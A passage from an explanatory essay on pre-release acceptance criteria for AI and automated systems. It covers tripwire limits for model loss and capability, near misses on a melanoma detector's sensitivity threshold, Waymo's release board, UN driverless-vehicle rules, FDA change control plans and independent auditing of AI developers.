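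The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest, since Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. They disagree mainly about how far to rely on loss because it is convenient. Loss seems best used as a tripwire, so that a low loss obliges a company to stop and test further but a high loss doesn't clear a model for release. Adding a second tripwire for the capability of the finished model would deal with Kaplan's first objection. With suitable limits, GPT-4.5 would have set off the loss tripwire and o3 the capability tripwire.

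## Who decides when results are in, and when a criterion may change

An acceptance limit stops a release only if somebody acts on the result, and acting is hardest after a near miss. Suppose the mole system has to meet twelve criteria and easily meets eleven. The twelfth requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 85%. The test includes 400 melanomas, so the system has to catch at least 355 to pass, but it catches only 354.

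There is a good case for releasing the system anyway, because it caught 88.5% of the melanomas, while general practitioners refer 80%. But if the developer accepts 354 because it is close to the required 355, the same reasoning would then justify accepting 353, and so on, so the developer would no longer have a limit.

### Refusing, weighing and restricting

The strictest rule is to refuse a system automatically if it misses any criterion. This protects patients from a developer who wants to sell the system and can always find a reason to excuse a miss. It also rejects many good systems, because twelve tests give a system twelve chances to fail by bad luck.

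The developer could instead have a board weigh all the evidence. This protects against rejecting a good system because of bad luck on one test. A board can also stop a system that met every limit but missed melanomas next to tattoos. However, its members usually know what a delay would cost the company. They may also let eleven good results outweigh a failure that should have blocked deployment, such as leaking patients' names.

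Releasing the system with restrictions limits the damage if the decision is wrong, but the restriction has to suit the failure. Using the mole system in ten clinics instead of a hundred reduces the total number of missed melanomas, but each patient in those ten clinics faces the same risk as in a full release. It would be better to allow the system only as a second opinion and require clinics to refer every mole that either the practitioner or the system finds suspicious. The clinics would then miss no more melanomas than they do now, provided the practitioners remain as careful.

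A developer can combine these rules if it writes the combination down before the test. It might release the system fully if it finds 355 melanomas or more, release it as a second opinion at 340 to 354, and refuse release below that. A privacy failure would mean refusal whatever the other results. A system could still narrowly miss 340, but it would then lose a role as a second opinion rather than full release. A system whose true sensitivity is exactly 85% has about an even chance of landing in the middle band, so the buyer should be willing to use such a system as a second opinion.

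### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo weighs the evidence and uses restrictions. Favarò and colleagues, who work for the company, list twelve criteria that it reviews before it releases new driving software:

- Two compare the car with human drivers, in simulated collision avoidance tests and on predicted crashes per million miles.
- Four cover other aspects of its driving: whether it blocks traffic, obeys traffic rules, behaves well near pedestrians and cyclists, and copes with situations likely to cause severe injuries.
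- Six mostly concern whether staff have done the necessary engineering work, on hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, bugs, unresolved risks and monitoring on the road.

The specialist in charge of each method recommends a target and later reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets, which the company sets or reconfirms before each round of evaluation.

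No criterion has formal priority over the others, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable. A single event can still block a release, and they report that this has happened. The board can also introduce the software gradually, exclude conditions such as dense fog, allow more miles in some cities than in others, or cap the fleet's total mileage.

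A mileage cap is useful when the board is unsure how safe a new version is. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers would have about 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the new version were only as safe as human drivers, a cap of one million miles would limit the expected number of such crashes to about 0.2 while the company gathered more evidence.

The paper contains no target values, and Favarò and colleagues refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. They explain that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum values, but first need to discuss more precisely which measures to use. That reasoning has some merit, because a minimum score on Waymo's collision tests would mean little to someone who has not seen the scenarios.

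Waymo's criteria have no numbers, so an outsider cannot tell whether a target was strict, whether the car met it, or whether the board relaxed it for this release. In *Safe to Deploy*, a blog post about the paper, Waymo's chief safety officer hopes that the company's openness will help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" looks like, but they cannot learn that without the numbers. Everyone who approves releases or checks the safety case is inside the company. Waymo's good crash record is evidence about the software it has already released, but does not show whether the board will follow its own rules next time.

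A company that wants to keep its targets secret could still publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them before testing. This is a short code calculated from the file containing the targets, and it changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who later received the file could confirm that the targets were the original ones, but would still have to judge whether they were strict enough.

### Fixed limits and safety cases

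The UN's 2026 rules for driverless vehicles also leave much to judgement. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. They must also run an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles on the road and report safety problems.

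One argument for this approach is that no list of tests can cover everything a car will meet, and a manufacturer could tune its software to the tests on the list. A safety case must cover the roads and weather in which the particular vehicle will operate. A test passed once before release also cannot account for later changes to the software. Consumer Reports, which criticises parts of the rules, welcomes the duty to keep the safety case valid after such changes.

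Flexibility also made it easier for countries with different legal systems to agree. European authorities approve vehicles before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own. A country that wants firmer requirements can add them. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions.

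Some of the objections come from the car industry. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supports the rules overall but objects that they require a car to match a "competent and careful human driver" without specifying how to measure this. It also objects to a requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable, so no driver could guarantee to meet it. The Alliance would prefer measurable limits for particular scenarios.

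Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, partly so that the American regulator can assess whether a car complies if safety questions come up later. It wants independent experts or the regulator to evaluate safety cases, but the Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess the full range of situations. The Alliance also argues that judging a company's processes is still subjective when a third party does it.

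Most countries combine both approaches when they license human drivers. An applicant has to read a sign at a fixed distance, and then an examiner judges how well they drive. Something similar would work for driverless cars, with fixed limits for abilities that testers can measure and a safety case for the rest. A car that failed to detect pedestrians reliably would not be allowed on the road, however persuasive its safety case was. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

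### Good and bad reasons to change a criterion

A useful question about any change is whether the developer would have made it if the system had passed.

Correcting a faulty measurement can be legitimate even after the results are in. Suppose a pathologist re-examines one of the 46 melanomas that the mole system missed and finds that it was actually a harmless mole. The system has then caught 354 of 399 melanomas, which is the pass mark for that total, so it passes.

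The correction may be right, but the developer looked for errors only where finding one would improve the system's results. Some of the 354 moles counted as correctly flagged may also have been harmless, and some of the moles labelled harmless may have been melanomas that the system missed. To correct the labels fairly, pathologists would have to recheck all the moles, or a random sample of each kind, without knowing how the system had classified them.

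New operating conditions are another good reason to change a criterion. If the clinics buy phones with a different camera, the criterion should include photographs from the new phones. A developer may also want to narrow the conditions after a failure. For example, if the system failed overall but did well at the five clinics with the newest phones, the developer might propose releasing it only for those phones. The idea is reasonable, but some group of clinics will nearly always look good by luck, so the developer should confirm the result on new patients photographed with the same phones.

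Lowering the limit because the system missed it is different, since nothing about the patients, the measurement or the harm has changed. If the developer lowered the limit from 85% to 84%, the pass mark would fall from 355 melanomas to 351. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 2%. One such reduction does little damage, but a developer who lowers the limit after each failure will eventually release every system.

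Sometimes a developer learns something that would have justified a lower limit from the start, such as evidence that practitioners refer 70% of melanomas rather than 80%. It can then use the new limit for the next test, on new cases, and publish the old result as a failure. This also applies to AI companies that revise their capability thresholds as their models approach them.

### Change plans for medical AI

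Developers of medical AI often want to improve a product after regulators authorise it, but filing a full new application for every version would be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets them agree on some changes with the agency in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The testing methods must include predefined acceptance criteria, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*.

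The FDA reviews the plan along with the product. If the agency authorises both, the developer can later make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The regulator therefore sees the limits before the new version's results exist, which the EU's AI Act does not guarantee. A plan does not permit new medical uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

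*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scans, while version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same limits as version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 also had to score no more than ten percentage points below version 1 on either measure. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

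| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since both intervals are far above −10. The test did not show that it was better, because the gain in sensitivity amounts to three patients.

The ten-point margin is generous for software that finds only 41% of cases. In a large enough trial, a version that found 33% could have passed, although it would have missed a fifth of the cases that version 1 found. Such losses cannot add up over several updates if the company compares each update with the version the FDA originally authorised.

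Using the same patients for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because neither version can get easier cases. But the company already knew how version 1 had done on those patients, and reusing them for every update could fit the software to those 300 people. Staff of IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, also took part in the study, so an independent test on new patients would be valuable.

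An update can meet the old limits and still have the original version's weaknesses. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung function. A plan that requires an update to be about as good as the original gives the company no reason to improve that rate.

According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, change plans work only for changes that a developer can foresee, and developers of innovative products often can't foresee them. The same article explains that the AI Act also allows such plans. Without one, a substantial update can trigger a new conformity assessment, the check that a product complies with the law. The cost of this assessment often leads manufacturers to leave their software unchanged, even when patients or clinical practice have changed and the software's accuracy is declining.

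### Exceptions and independent checks

Someone will eventually ask for an exception to the criteria, however carefully the developer writes them. Before testing starts, the developer should name the person who can grant exceptions, and that person's pay should not depend on sales. Each exception needs a decision date, a written reason and an expiry date, so that it does not become permanent. Waymo has a similar procedure for individual risks. If a risk is still above "very low" after the company has tried to reduce it, somebody has to review and approve it, and staff track it against a deadline.

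Counting the exceptions is also useful, because if half of a company's releases needed one, either the limits are badly chosen or nobody is enforcing them.

The people who run the tests should not report to the people who sell the product. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) recommend third-party reviewers to reduce conflicts of interest in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They note that outside auditors may lack access to important data, while internal auditors have access but also a conflict of interest. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include another department of the same company. A buyer who hears about a "third-party" review should therefore ask who employs the reviewers.

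An outside organisation can also keep the test cases and the results, as a contractor did with the results in the IDx-DR trial. If the organisation runs every test itself and records each attempt, the developer cannot tune the system to the cases or report only the attempt that passed.

Finally, the criterion, the result, and any later changes or exceptions should be public so that people outside the process can object. This includes failures that the developer has since fixed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's terms for outside safety assessors would give AI companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Time for repairs makes sense when a finding would help attackers. But if the published report describes only the repaired model, readers will not learn that the company was about to release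 one that failed.

Where the AI Act allows self-assessment instead of an outside check, the same company can choose the pass limit, run the test and decide whether a near miss is good enough.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to bring in outsiders under a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

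The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they will start work up to a month before the standards are due. Each company sets its own standards, so it could pass its audit by choosing easy ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?", though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Kim and colleagues describe training and accreditation for AI auditors as still at an early stage.

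Even without agreed standards, an auditor could check whether a company wrote down its limits before each test, how many times it ran the test, and who approved the release if the model missed a limit. The auditor would only need access to the dated records and would not have to know how safe a model ought to be.
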